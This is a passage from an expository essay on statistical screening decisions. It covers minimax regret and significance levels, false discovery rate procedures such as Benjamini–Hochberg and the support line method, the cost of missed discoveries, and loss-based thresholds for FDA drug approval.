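Tetenov multiplies the worst regret from adopting by K, then chooses the cutoff that minimizes the larger of this number and the worst regret from rejecting. A higher cutoff reduces the regret from adopting and increases the regret from rejecting, so the best cutoff makes the two numbers equal. K serves the same purpose as ω, but it applies to each unit of lost value instead of each mistake. With K = 3, adopting a treatment that shortens life by a month counts three times as much as rejecting one that lengthens it by a month.

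The calculation also works in reverse, giving the K that would justify a given significance level. For a 5% test, the cutoff is 1.64 standard errors. The expected regret from adopting a worse treatment is greatest when that treatment is 0.41 standard errors worse than the existing one. Such a treatment passes the test 2% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.41 × 0.02, or about 0.0082 standard errors. The expected regret from rejecting a better treatment is greatest when that treatment is 1.46 standard errors better than the existing one. It fails the test 57% of the time, for an expected regret of 0.837 standard errors. Dividing 0.837 by 0.0082 gives a K of about 102. The table gives K for other significance levels.

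| One-sided level | Cutoff (standard errors) | Worst regret from adopting | Worst regret from rejecting | Implied K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 1 |
| 34% | 0.41 | 0.094 | 0.282 | 3 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.0082 | 0.837 | 102 |
| 2.5% | 1.96 | 0.0037 | 1.026 | 280 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.0013 | 1.264 | 970 |

The 2.5% row applies to the common two-sided 5% test, because only half of that 5% falls on the side where the planner would adopt the treatment.

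Suppose a trial measures the change in a recovery rate with a standard error of two percentage points. Under a 5% test, the largest expected loss from adopting a worse treatment is 16 recoveries per 100,000 patients, while the largest from rejecting a better one is about 1,670.

These weights are much larger than 19 and 99 because the cost of a mistake now depends on the size of the treatment's effect. When every mistake had the same cost, the worst false positives were treatments with no effect, which pass 5% of the time. Now adopting those treatments costs nothing, and treatments harmful enough to matter seldom pass.

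*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports a similar comparison for a trial with 145 patients in each of two groups, where each patient either recovers or doesn't. The worst regret is 0.05 under a 5% test and 0.01 under the "empirical success" rule, which picks whichever treatment did better in the trial. The 5% test does worst when the true recovery rates differ by about 8 percentage points, a gain most doctors would want. At that difference, it picks the inferior treatment about 60% of the time.

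The empirical success rule, the 50% test in the first row of the table, is the minimax-regret rule when K = 1. *Getting the Most Out of A/B Tests Using the Asymptotic Minimax-Regret Criteria* likewise advises firms that test a marketing action on a random group of customers to adopt the action whenever its estimated effect is positive. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) again finds the 1% and 5% tests more conservative than minimax regret, in a more general setting.

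Some people dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, which could justify requiring more than a positive estimate. But a planner who weights losses three times as heavily as gains should test at the 34% significance level, which requires an estimate only 0.41 standard errors above zero. Tetenov concludes that loss aversion cannot easily explain the significance levels in common use.

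### How far the number can be trusted

The figure of 102 is the weight that would make a 5% test optimal for a planner who accepts minimax regret, not a measure of anyone's values. Whether a planner should accept minimax regret is open to dispute.

The most serious objection, I think most screeners would agree, is that a worst case ignores the base rate.

The weight that justifies a 5% test falls quickly once the planner has some idea of what new treatments are usually like. If every effect size is equally plausible before the trial, a result exactly at the 5% cutoff justifies adoption for weights up to about 80. If true effects are centred on zero and typically about as large as the standard error, the figure is about 20. If the average new treatment is harmful by 1.64 standard errors, with the same spread, the figure is 1, so a planner who weights harms and benefits equally should use exactly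 the 5% cutoff. A strict test can therefore reflect either low expectations of the treatments or a strong aversion to false positives, and we cannot tell which from the significance level alone.

Defenders of minimax regret reply that planners often have no reliable base rate, and that people who disagree about the base rate can still agree on a worst case. The criterion is also less pessimistic than the older worst-case rule that Wald favoured, which compares outcomes instead of regret. The worst outcome of any new treatment is harm, so a planner who follows that rule never adopts one. Minimax regret avoids this by also counting the benefits lost when a treatment is rejected.

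Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, raises two further problems. The first is that in many applications the worst case is an extreme situation that nobody expects to meet. This matters less for Tetenov's calculation, where the worst effects are ordinary in size, at 0.41 and 1.46 standard errors. The second is that expected regret averages over all the results a trial might have produced. It can help a planner choose a rule in advance, but it does not measure how good the decision is for the result the trial did produce. Opocher suggests waiting for the data and then limiting the worst case to the possibilities the data have not ruled out.

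Average regret also doesn't show how widely regret varies. In *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022) imagine a trial with 100 successes and 99 failures, where the existing treatment would score zero. The empirical success rule gives the new treatment to everyone, but with 99 successes and 100 failures it would give it to nobody. Kitagawa and colleagues propose squaring the regret before averaging it, so that large losses count for more. The best rule then gives the new treatment to 54% of the population in the first case and 46% in the second. In another of their examples, the new treatment is better by one standard error. The empirical success rule has a 16% chance of losing the whole benefit, while their rule has a 1.4% chance of losing more than 95% of it. However, their rule has a higher average regret, 0.21 instead of 0.16.

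Opocher doubts that a government would give a treatment to a randomly chosen part of its population. A screener who makes many unrelated decisions also has less need of such a rule, because good and bad luck will largely cancel out.

Manski and Tetenov (2014), in *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules*, judge a rule by a chosen quantile of its results instead of the average, such as the outcome that it matches or beats 80% of the time. Only the probabilities of error then matter, and both kinds of error count equally. US guidance on trials of medical devices accepts a 5% chance of a false positive and up to a 20% chance of a miss. Manski and Tetenov call this unequal treatment illogical from the standpoint of decision theory, and suggest that an agency content with a 20% risk might prefer to make the two chances equal. With normal data, that would change 5% and 20% to about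 11% each. But this suggestion assumes that neither mistake deserves extra weight, and a regulator may disagree.

A fixed significance level never trades one kind of error against the other, so it becomes wasteful as the evidence improves. Suppose that in the 1,000-candidate example a better test doubles the distance between good and bad candidates, from 2 to 4 standard deviations. A screener who stays at the 5% level now finds 99 of the 100 good candidates but still selects 45 bad ones, and a candidate right at the cutoff has less than a 3% chance of being good. A screener who instead kept ω at 0.40 would raise the cutoff to 2.32, select only 9 bad candidates and miss about 5 good ones.

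A fixed significance level is usually defended as a convention that people can depart from for good reason. The international guidelines for drug trials, which Manski and Tetenov quote, set the chance of a false positive at 5% or less and the chance of a miss at 10% to 20%. They also say that the choice may depend on how plausible the treatment was beforehand and on what the results are for, and that other values may be acceptable or even preferable. A regulator who followed that advice would be taking the base rate and the costs of errors into account without having to write either down.

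In later work, Tetenov defends strict tests on different grounds, arguing that they discourage companies from submitting products they know are useless. The calculation also changes if the planner can wait. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) applies the same kind of weighting to a planner who can pay for a second round of data before deciding.

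## False discoveries across a list and at its margin

A significance level limits how many of the bad candidates get through. Someone who must pay to follow up every selection usually cares more about the false discovery rate (FDR). If a screener selects R candidates, of whom V are bad, the FDR is the expected value of V/R, with V/R set to zero when nobody is selected.

A candidate's local false discovery rate is the probability that a candidate with exactly that score is bad, which is one minus the posterior probability of being good. The FDR is in effect the average of the local rates of everyone on the list.

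In the 1,000-candidate example with ω = 1, 16 of the 62 selected candidates (about 26%) are bad. But the local rate is 2% for a candidate who scores 4, 14% for one who scores 3, and 50% for the last one admitted, who scores 2.10.

The false nondiscovery rate is the expected share of good candidates among those passed over. Here it is 54 out of 938, or about 6%. It is easily confused with the share of good candidates that the screener misses, which is 54%. When good candidates are rare, a low false nondiscovery rate is little evidence of good screening, since selecting nobody would give a rate of only 10%.

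A 5% limit on the chance of a false discovery can apply to each candidate or to the average across the list, and the choice can change the list considerably. Suppose five genes have a 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 30% chance of being false leads. Applying the limit to each gene selects two. Applying it to the average selects four, because the first four chances average 4.75%, even though the fourth gene's chance is twice the limit. *A Bayesian model selection approach for identifying differentially expressed transcripts* describes both rules for finding genes whose activity differs between conditions. The limit on each gene kept the FDR well below its target but sometimes missed many real differences, so the paper also offers the limit on the average.

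### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Calculating these chances requires a base rate and some idea of how good candidates score, and many screeners have neither. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure in 1995 that needs only p-values. A candidate's p-value is the chance that a candidate with no merit would score at least as well. The screener chooses a target q, sorts the m candidates from the smallest p-value to the largest, and finds the largest k for which

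p(k) ≤ qk/m

where p(k) is the kth smallest p-value. The screener then selects the first k candidates.

A bad candidate's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so if all m candidates were bad, about m × p(k) of them would have a p-value of p(k) or less. The actual number is k, so dividing m × p(k) by k gives a slightly pessimistic estimate of the share of the list that is bad. The procedure selects the longest list for which this estimate is at most q.

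The table shows the procedure for 20 candidates and a target of 20%. The twelve candidates not shown all have p-values above their limits.

| Length of list, k | p-value of last candidate | Limit, qk/m | Estimated bad candidates | Estimated share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 6% |
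| 5 | 0.031 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 12% |
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.06 | 0.96 | 16% |
| 7 | 0.066 | 0.07 | 1.32 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.150 | 0.08 | 3.00 | 38% |

The screener selects seven candidates. If the candidates are independent, the FDR of this procedure equals q times the share of all candidates that are bad, so it never exceeds the target, however the good candidates score.

The last three selections look much worse than the average, though. Their p-values lie between 0.012 and 0.066, and about 1.1 of 20 bad candidates would fall in that range by chance. The estimated share of false discoveries is therefore more than a third among these three, compared with 19% for the whole list.

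### Why the average is the wrong place to put the cost ratio

The loss function shows what to do about such candidates. If there are G good candidates and the screener selects R − V of them, the total cost is

ωV + G − (R − V) = G + (1 + ω)V − R

The screener cannot change G, so the aim is to minimise (1 + ω)V − R. Adding a candidate whose local rate is r changes the expected value of this quantity by (1 + ω)r − 1, which is negative when r is below 1/(1 + ω). Sun and Cai proved in 2007 that selecting every candidate with a local rate of at most 1/(1 + ω) minimises the expected loss when the candidates are independent draws from one mixture of good and bad. This is the same as the break-even rule, because a candidate whose chance of being good is ω/(1 + ω) has a local rate of 1/(1 + ω).

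Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2023) show in *The edge of discovery* that a screener who uses the same number, 1/(1 + ω), as a target for the FDR only breaks even. If a fraction 1/(1 + ω) of the list is bad, there are exactly ω good selections for each bad one, so the bad selections cancel the entire benefit of the good ones. With ω = 19, the target would be 5%, and each false lead would cancel the benefit of nineteen real discoveries.

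In the 1,000-candidate example with ω = 1, an average false discovery rate of 50% corresponds to a cutoff of about 1.40. The screener selects 73 bad candidates and 73 good ones and misses 27 good ones. The total cost is 100 units, the same as for selecting nobody. The last candidate admitted has an 80% chance of being bad. At the correct cutoff of 2.10, the total cost is 70 units.

Soloff and colleagues therefore look at the last discovery, which has the largest p-value. If the chance that it is false is above 1/(1 + ω), dropping it lowers the expected loss, however good the rest of the list is. They reran simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper and found that, in some settings, the last discovery was false more than 30% of the time even though the procedure kept the FDR at 5%. Keeping that discovery makes sense only if one false lead is acceptable for about every two real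 ones.

One of their simulations had 64 candidates, each with a three-quarters chance of being worthless. The rest had true effects of 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5 standard errors. With a target of 20%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure had an FDR of 15%, exactly as the theory predicts. But the last discovery was false more than half the time.

This doesn't mean that the procedure failed, because it doesn't guarantee anything about the last discovery, or that people who use a 10% FDR are too lenient. As Soloff and colleagues point out, someone content with a 10% average must be willing to accept some more doubtful candidates, perhaps with a local rate of 20% or 30%.

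No fixed conversion exists between the two rates. The table below applies the break-even rule to the 1,000 candidates, first with the original test and then with the better one, which sets good and bad candidates twice as far apart.

| ω | Highest local rate accepted | FDR, original test | FDR, better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 63% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 26% | 5% |
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 1% |

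With the better test, most of the selected candidates are obviously good. This lowers the average chance that a selected candidate is bad, but the last one selected is as doubtful as before. A screener would therefore need to know how strong the evidence is before choosing an FDR target to match ω. Soloff and colleagues tried targets of a half, a tenth and a hundredth of 1/(1 + ω), with ω = 4 and 80% of candidates bad. Each target did well for some strengths of evidence and badly for others.

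### The support line procedure

Their alternative, the support line procedure, uses the same sorted p-values as Benjamini and Hochberg's. The screener chooses a level ℓ, calculates

p(k) − ℓk/m

for every possible length of list, including zero, and selects the length at which this number is lowest. (If there is a tie, the longer list wins.) Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure instead takes the longest list for which the number is zero or less.

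Suppose ω = 4 for the 20 candidates above, so that ℓ = 1/(1 + ω) = 20%. A list of k candidates contains an estimated 20 × p(k) bad ones, so its cost relative to selecting nobody is about 5 × 20 × p(k) − k. For lists of one to eight candidates, this is −0.9, −1.7, −2.4, −2.8, −1.9, −1.2, −0.4 and +7.0. The support line procedure stops at four candidates, where the estimated saving is greatest, at 2.8. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure continues to seven, where the estimated saving is only 0.4.

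Soloff and colleagues prove that the chance that the last candidate selected is bad is exactly ℓ times the share of all candidates that are bad. Each bad candidate has a chance of exactly ℓ/m of being the last one selected, wherever the other p-values lie, and adding up these chances over all the bad candidates gives the result. A screener who knows ω can therefore set ℓ to 1/(1 + ω) without knowing the base rate or how the good candidates score.

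This choice is a little too strict because it treats every candidate as potentially bad. The screener can correct it by using the large p-values, which come mostly from bad candidates, to estimate the share that are bad. If 400 of 1,000 p-values are above one half, roughly 800 candidates are bad, and ℓ can rise from 20% to 25%.

The guarantee is an average over many uses, and a single list can do worse. In one of the paper's examples, with ℓ = 20%, the local rate of the last selection stays below about 24% in 95% of cases when there are 1,000 candidates, and below about 21% when there are 64,000. The proof also assumes that candidates are independent and that a smaller p-value always means stronger evidence. When Soloff and colleagues simulated correlated scores, the last selection was a false discovery more often than the target allowed. When smaller p-values didn't always mean stronger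 evidence, some candidates in the middle of the list were more likely to be false discoveries than the last one.

### Limiting a rate or pricing each error

An FDR limit and a cost ratio can lead to the same list. Sun and Cai showed that, under fairly general conditions, the rule that misses the fewest good candidates within a given FDR limit is the break-even rule for some value of ω. (Their version of the FDR is the expected number of bad selections divided by the expected number of selections.) Meskaldji, Thiran and Morgenthaler (2018) note in *Optimality in multiple comparison procedures* that economists would call that ω the shadow price of the limit.

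But the shadow price changes with the evidence and the base rate. In the 1,000-candidate example, a 5% FDR corresponds to an ω of about 9 with the original test and about 1 with the better one. A screener who keeps the same limit after improving the test is acting as though false positives had become about nine times less serious. Few people would defend that policy, even though a fixed limit sounds consistent.

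An FDR limit also allows weak candidates to be selected because others on the list are strong. Suppose 95 candidates are certain to be good, and a further group each have a 10% chance. With a 5% limit, the screener can add five of the weaker group to the 95, since the expected number of bad selections is then 4.5 out of 100. Without the 95, none of the five could be selected. Under a cost ratio, the weaker candidates are worth selecting only if ω is below 1/9, whether or not the 95 are on the list.

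A 5% FDR means one false lead on a list of 20 but a hundred on a list of 2,000, and Meskaldji and colleagues object that a small percentage of a long list can be a large number of errors. They gave each real discovery a value of 1 and each false one a cost of ω, then simulated screens of 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. They compared a range of procedures, from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of candidates, to Benjamini and Hochberg's. Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure did best only when ω was fairly small. But they kept the level at 5% throughout, and a lower FDR target might have narrowed the gap at larger values of ω.

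Some software lets the user limit either the local rate or the overall FDR. *Semi-parametric empirical bayes method for multiplet detection in snATAC-seq* describes a program that detects measurements in which two or more cells have been mistaken for one. By default, it flags a measurement when the local rate is below 20%, which suits a user for whom ω is 4. The user can instead limit the overall FDR to 20%, but the last measurements flagged may then have local rates well above 20%.

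### Losses built from counts and from rates

A screener could also put a price on the rates themselves. Müller, Parmigiani and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Sample Size for Multiple Testing*, considered several losses of this kind while working out how many microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, a laboratory should run. One adds up the errors, with a weight on the false positives, and leads to the break-even rule. Another replaces the two counts with the two rates:

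ω × (bad candidates selected / all selected) + (good candidates passed over / all passed over)

The rate-based loss can produce strange decisions. Suppose ω = 1 and there are 1,000 candidates, of whom ten each have a 90% chance of being good and the other 990 each have a 1% chance. If the screener selects the ten, the expected share of bad candidates among those selected is 10% and the expected share of good candidates among those rejected is 1%, for a total of 0.11. If the screener selects nobody, the first share is zero and the second is 1.9%, for a total of 0.019. The rate-based loss is therefore lower when the screener rejects ten candidates who are each 90% likely to be good. A loss that counts errors instead favours selecting them, because doing so reduces the expected number of errors from 18.9 to 10.9.

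Removing 980 of the hopeless candidates leaves the total for selecting the ten at 0.11 but raises the total for selecting nobody to 0.455, because nearly half of the rejected candidates are now good. This reverses the best decision about the ten, although nothing about them has changed and nobody would have selected the 980 anyway.

This happens because each rate has its own denominator. One bad pick on a list of one adds as much to the loss as a hundred bad picks on a list of a hundred, while a missed candidate among a thousand rejections adds very little. Wu and Peña (2013), in *Bayes multiple decision functions*, also allow the screener to divide the misses by the number of good candidates. With that denominator, in the first version of the example, selecting the ten gives a loss of about 0.6 and selecting nobody gives a loss of 1, so the screener selects the ten.

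When losses are based on rates, the screener cannot fix a cutoff in advance. Wu and Peña solve this by finding the best list of each length and then comparing those lists. For seven candidates, this means comparing 8 lists instead of all 128.

Rates can still be the right thing to price. A laboratory whose reputation depends on the proportion of its announced findings that hold up may really be harmed more by one failure out of two than by five out of a hundred. Most screeners, I suspect, pay for their mistakes one at a time, and for them a loss based on counts is closer to the truth. (Counts still treat all mistakes of the same kind as equally costly.)

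Müller and colleagues also considered treating the two goals separately, by limiting one rate and minimising the other. This approach limits the average local rate of the list. In *FDR and Bayesian Multiple Comparisons Rules*, Müller, Parmigiani and Rice (2006) derive a similar rule by varying Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to use sorted posterior probabilities instead of p-values.

### The case for FDR control when nobody knows the costs

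The argument for the break-even rule depends on the screener being able to state ω and estimate the local rates. A geneticist with 10,000 genes to test may be unable to do either. The geneticist can still use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, whose guarantee holds for any number of candidates and for some kinds of positively correlated scores. Soloff and colleagues acknowledged these advantages and had not yet extended their own method to such cases.

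An FDR is also easy to explain to whoever is paying. If every follow-up experiment costs about the same, a 10% FDR means about a tenth of the money will go to false leads. Nobody has to estimate how much a missed discovery is worth, which is often the hardest number to find.

The procedure also adapts to the base rate. Bogdan, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic Bayes-Optimality Under Sparsity of Some Multiple Testing Procedures*, studied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure as the number of candidates grows and good ones become ever rarer. Over a wide range of base rates, its total expected cost approaches that of a screener who knows the base rate and the distribution of scores, even though it uses neither. But this result describes a limit, and Soloff and colleagues found large losses with the share of good candidates fixed at 20%.

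Bogdan and colleagues also found that the best FDR target depends on the cost ratio, and should be low when false positives do relatively more harm. Choosing a target of 5% instead of 20% is therefore a judgement about costs, even if the screener never states it. As with a significance level, the implied ω equals the odds that the last candidate selected is good. If that candidate's local false discovery rate is 30%, ω is about 2.3 (0.7/0.3).

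## What a missed opportunity costs

To set ω directly, a screener must assign a cost to each type of error. A laboratory can usually estimate the cost of a false lead, which is roughly that of a follow-up experiment. The cost of a missed discovery is harder to estimate because it depends on what happens after the rejection.

### What takes the candidate's place

The cost of a miss is the value of the rejected candidate minus the value of whatever takes its place. Suppose a foundation is considering a $100,000 grant for a project that will lead to a discovery worth $1 million if it is good and to nothing if it is bad. If nobody else would make the discovery, rejecting a good project loses $900,000 (the discovery's value minus the grant), and funding a bad one loses $100,000. So ω is 1/9, and the foundation should fund the project if it has more than a 10% chance of being good.

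Now suppose another team will make the same discovery a few months later whatever the foundation does, and the delay lowers its value to $880,000. Funding a good project then adds $120,000 of value for a $100,000 grant, so a miss costs only $20,000. A grant to a bad project still wastes $100,000. This raises ω to 5 and the break-even probability to 83%, although neither the project nor the evidence for it has changed.

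The foundation can usually only guess what other teams will do. If it estimates that the other team has a 50% chance of success, the expected cost of a miss is $460,000 and the break-even probability is 18%.

A rejected candidate may also come back. Suppose there is no other team, but the applicant will reapply next year with a 60% chance of success, and the delay takes $100,000 off the discovery's value. The foundation can then expect to recover 60% of $800,000, or $480,000, so a miss costs $420,000 instead of $900,000. Bad projects can come back too, so rejecting them now saves slightly less. In the Dutch breast screening data, the 992 cancers that radiologists apparently missed at one screen and caught at the next were misses of this kind. The delay between the two screens can matter a great deal for a fast-growing tumour and very little for a slow one.

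When places are limited, rejecting one candidate means accepting another, so a wrong rejection loses only the difference in value between them. A funder that gives its last grant to a project worth $900,000 instead of one worth $1 million loses $100,000.

### Charging more for larger misses

Most of the loss functions so far penalize every miss equally. He, Sarkar and Zhao (2014), in *Capturing the Severity of Type II Errors in High-Dimensional Multiple Testing*, argue that this is often unrealistic. A laboratory that follows up an inactive gene wastes one experiment, whichever gene it is, but it loses more by overlooking a gene with a strong effect than one with a weak effect.

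They keep a fixed cost of ω for each false positive and charge s(μ) for missing a candidate whose true effect is μ. This severity function is zero when there is no effect and never falls as the effect gets larger. Let w be the average of s(μ) over good candidates with a particular score. A miss at that score then costs w on average instead of one unit, so the break-even rule becomes

p > ω/(ω + w)

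A candidate that would be very valuable if good has a high w and needs a lower probability.

An example with 1,000 candidates shows how this moves the cutoff. Of these, 900 are bad, with a true effect of zero. Of the 100 good ones, 50 have an effect of 1 and 50 have an effect of 3, measured in standard deviations of the noise. One loss function assigns a loss of 1 to every miss. The other assigns a loss of half the effect, which is 0.5 for a weak candidate and 1.5 for a strong one, so the average over all the good candidates is still 1.

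| ω | Cutoff with equal charges | Average severity of a miss at that cutoff | Cutoff with charges by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 2.27 |
| 9 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 3.05 |

Penalizing missed candidates by size, rather than equally, raises a low cutoff and lowers a high one. When the cutoff is low, most good candidates near it are weak, so an equal penalty overstates the loss from missing them. With ω = 1/9, raising the cutoff from 1.05 to 1.32 removes 47 bad candidates, along with five weak good ones and one strong one. Most good candidates near a high cutoff are strong, so keeping them justifies accepting a few more bad ones.

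The shape of the severity function is a judgement about value. Fuki, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Hunting for Significance*, charge for the square of the effect, so missing an effect of 4 costs sixteen times as much as missing an effect of 1. Under an earlier proposal by Scott and Berger, which charges in proportion to the effect, it costs four times as much. Fuki and colleagues chose the square partly for convenience. If g(z) is the density of good candidates' scores, the average squared effect of good candidates who score z is

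z² + 1 + g″(z)/g(z) + 2z·g′(z)/g(z)

A screener can therefore estimate w from the distribution of scores without first working out the distribution of true effects. (If every good candidate has an effect of 2, the formula gives 4 at every score, as it should.)

He and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In one, they compared lists of equal length and found that using severity left out less of the total squared effect, because severity can also change the order of candidates. The other simulation is less convincing. The good candidates had effects of −3 and 4, and the method's weighted measure of missed candidates was as low as 15% of a standard method's. But they also used the severity weights to calculate the false discovery rate, so each true discovery counted as 9 or 16. A 5% limit on this weighted rate allows between 32% and 46% of the selected candidates to be bad. Much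 of the improvement must come from this looser limit.

### Effects that are neither zero nor large

A severity function still divides candidates into those with an effect and those without one. In *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026) object to this division in research. They argue that effects are rarely exactly zero and that no finite amount of data can distinguish a zero effect from a tiny one. They also reject the usual assumption that a study's chance of a significant result is either 5%, if there is no effect, or a high value such as 80%, if there is one. Researchers don't know the true effect when they plan a study, so the actual chances are spread across the whole range.

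They analysed 16 collections of results, about 180,000 studies in all, from fields including medicine, economics and psychology. For each collection they estimated how large true effects are relative to their standard errors, after adjusting for the tendency to publish significant results. A result exactly at the usual significance cutoff had an 81% to 97% chance of pointing in the right direction, depending on the collection. The chance that an exact repeat of the study would be significant in the same direction was only 30% to 44%. A screener who treats every failed replication as a false discovery would therefore conclude that most such findings are bad, while one who only asks about direction would conclude that most are good. (These figures assume honest studies. They do not apply to results from fraud or selective analysis.)

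One reply is that a decision can be yes or no even when quality varies by degree. The screener needs a dividing line, but can put it at the point where a candidate becomes worth selecting rather than at zero. The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes such a rule. A trial succeeds if the probability that the drug's effect exceeds a minimum worthwhile size, a, is greater than a chosen level, c. A "good" drug is then one with an effect above a, and c serves as the break-even probability.

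That answers the objection about zero, but the simple rule still ignores the size of the effects. Suppose drug A has a 60% chance of adding one month of life and a 40% chance of taking away six. Drug B has a 60% chance of adding six months and a 40% chance of taking away one. Both are 60% likely to be good, so with ω = 1 the simple rule accepts both. But on average, drug A shortens life by 1.8 months, while drug B lengthens it by 3.2.

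The remedy is to weight both kinds of error by their size, measured from the dividing line. If losses and gains count equally, the screener selects whenever the average effect, given the evidence, is above the line. The calculation then doesn't need the categories. If losses count for more, the screener can give them more weight, as in calculations of asymmetric regret.

The loss function used by He and colleagues barely penalizes missing a negligible effect, which is sensible, but it also doesn't penalize selecting one. Following up a gene with a negligible effect wastes as much money as following up a gene with no effect. Sorting candidates into two categories works best when quality is a yes or no, as with cancer, or when candidates within each category differ little in value.

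### Misses that nobody sees

Even a screener with the right loss function may have no data on misses, because few screeners follow up the candidates they reject. This lack of data affects decision-makers' incentives. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that drugs with severe side effects have reached the US and European markets even under current standards, which regulators are "understandably reluctant" to relax. An official who approves such a drug can expect public criticism. One who rejects a good drug can expect complaints from its maker and perhaps from some patients, but usually nobody can prove the decision was wrong.

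Suppose society considers the two errors equally bad, but only one miss in ten comes to light. An official who wants to avoid blame will act as though ω were 10, and will require a 91% chance that a candidate is good, instead of 50%, before selecting them. In the original 1,000-candidate example, this raises the cutoff from 2.10 to 3.25. The official then selects almost no bad candidates but misses 89 of the 100 good ones. Because most of those misses never come to light, the official's record looks excellent even though the total cost to society rises from 70 units to 90.

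A screener can learn about the good candidates it missed by following up a random sample of rejections. At the 2.10 cutoff, the example has 938 rejected candidates, of whom 54 are good. A sample of 100 would contain about six good ones on average and would be large enough to estimate the total number of misses to within about 20. A funder could do this by giving small grants to a few randomly chosen projects that it would otherwise turn down. A drug regulator can hardly approve rejected drugs at random, but it can look at what happened in countries that approved them.

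### Drug approval as a test

The FDA usually requires that a drug with no benefit have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) examines whether that limit makes sense for different diseases. The 2015 working paper describes their model in detail.

In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, a drug is equally likely to be effective or to be useless with side effects. Approving a useless drug does each patient harm c₁, and rejecting an effective one does each patient harm c₂, so ω = c₁/c₂. The model also counts harm from the trial itself, because participants may take a useless drug with side effects and each extra participant delays an effective drug for everyone who needs it. Montazerhodjat and Lo choose the trial's size and cutoff together to minimise the total expected harm. For a given size, the cutoff follows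 the same formula as in the 1,000-candidate example, with a base rate of 50%.

Both costs come from a 2010 study of ill health in the United States:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people living with the disease)

Each year lived with disability has a weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). The weight for the terminal phase of cancer without medication is 0.519. The same formula applied to the adverse effects of medical treatment gives c₁ = 0.07, which Montazerhodjat and Lo use for every drug. The table shows some of their results.

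| Disease | Severity, c₂ | ω | Optimal chance that a useless drug passes | Patients per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 0.10 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 0.14 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 0.16 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 0.39 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 0.58 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
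| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The optimal rate is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases studied and below it for the other five. Isakov and colleagues' published version gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The FDA has several programmes that speed up the review of drugs for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of a different statistical threshold in the programmes' published descriptions.

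The optimal rate depends heavily on the base rate, the chance that a drug works. If that chance is 60% instead of 50% for a pancreatic cancer drug, the optimal rate jumps from 27.9% to 51.2%. If the trial stayed at 1,027 patients per arm, the optimal rate would rise only to about 33%. The rest of the increase comes from the optimal trial size falling to roughly 700 patients per arm. A base rate of 25% lowers the optimal rate to about 9%, and a base rate of 10% lowers it to about 4%. Even under these pessimistic assumptions, the optimal rate for pancreatic cancer stays above the usual limit, though well below 28%. For ischaemic heart disease, a base rate of 25% lowers the optimal rate to about 1%, which reverses the conclusion that the usual limit is too strict.

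The model also overstates the harm of a miss for most drugs. When the regulator rejects an effective drug, the model counts the whole burden of the disease as the loss to patients, as though the drug were a cure, but the drug in the model improves the measured outcome by only an eighth of a standard deviation. If it relieved a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, ω would be about 1 and the optimal rate would be just under 4%. The severity figures allow for existing treatments, which is why prostate cancer scores so low, but they leave out other drugs in development and the possibility of another trial.

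Other simplifications could push the answer either way. The model uses the same figure for side effects whether the drug is a harsh chemotherapy or a mild tablet, though Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest using data from earlier trials to improve it. Van Zwet and colleagues' objection applies to the assumption that a drug either works or doesn't. The model also leaves out the money that patients and insurers spend on useless drugs. The ordering of the diseases is more believable than the percentages, because it depends mainly on how much patients stand to lose.

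### What regulators have done since

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2026 allows companies using Bayesian methods to propose a standard that minimises expected loss, taking into account the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one. It also mentions the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments, but gives no numbers or worked example. *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, welcomes the passage but describes it as a single, highly generic paragraph.

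A larger change came in February 2026, when Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad announced that one main trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough for approval. BioPharma Dive reported that this ended a two-trial standard dating from the 1960s, although many recent drugs had already been approved with one. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals had most often rested on a single study since 2017. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy.

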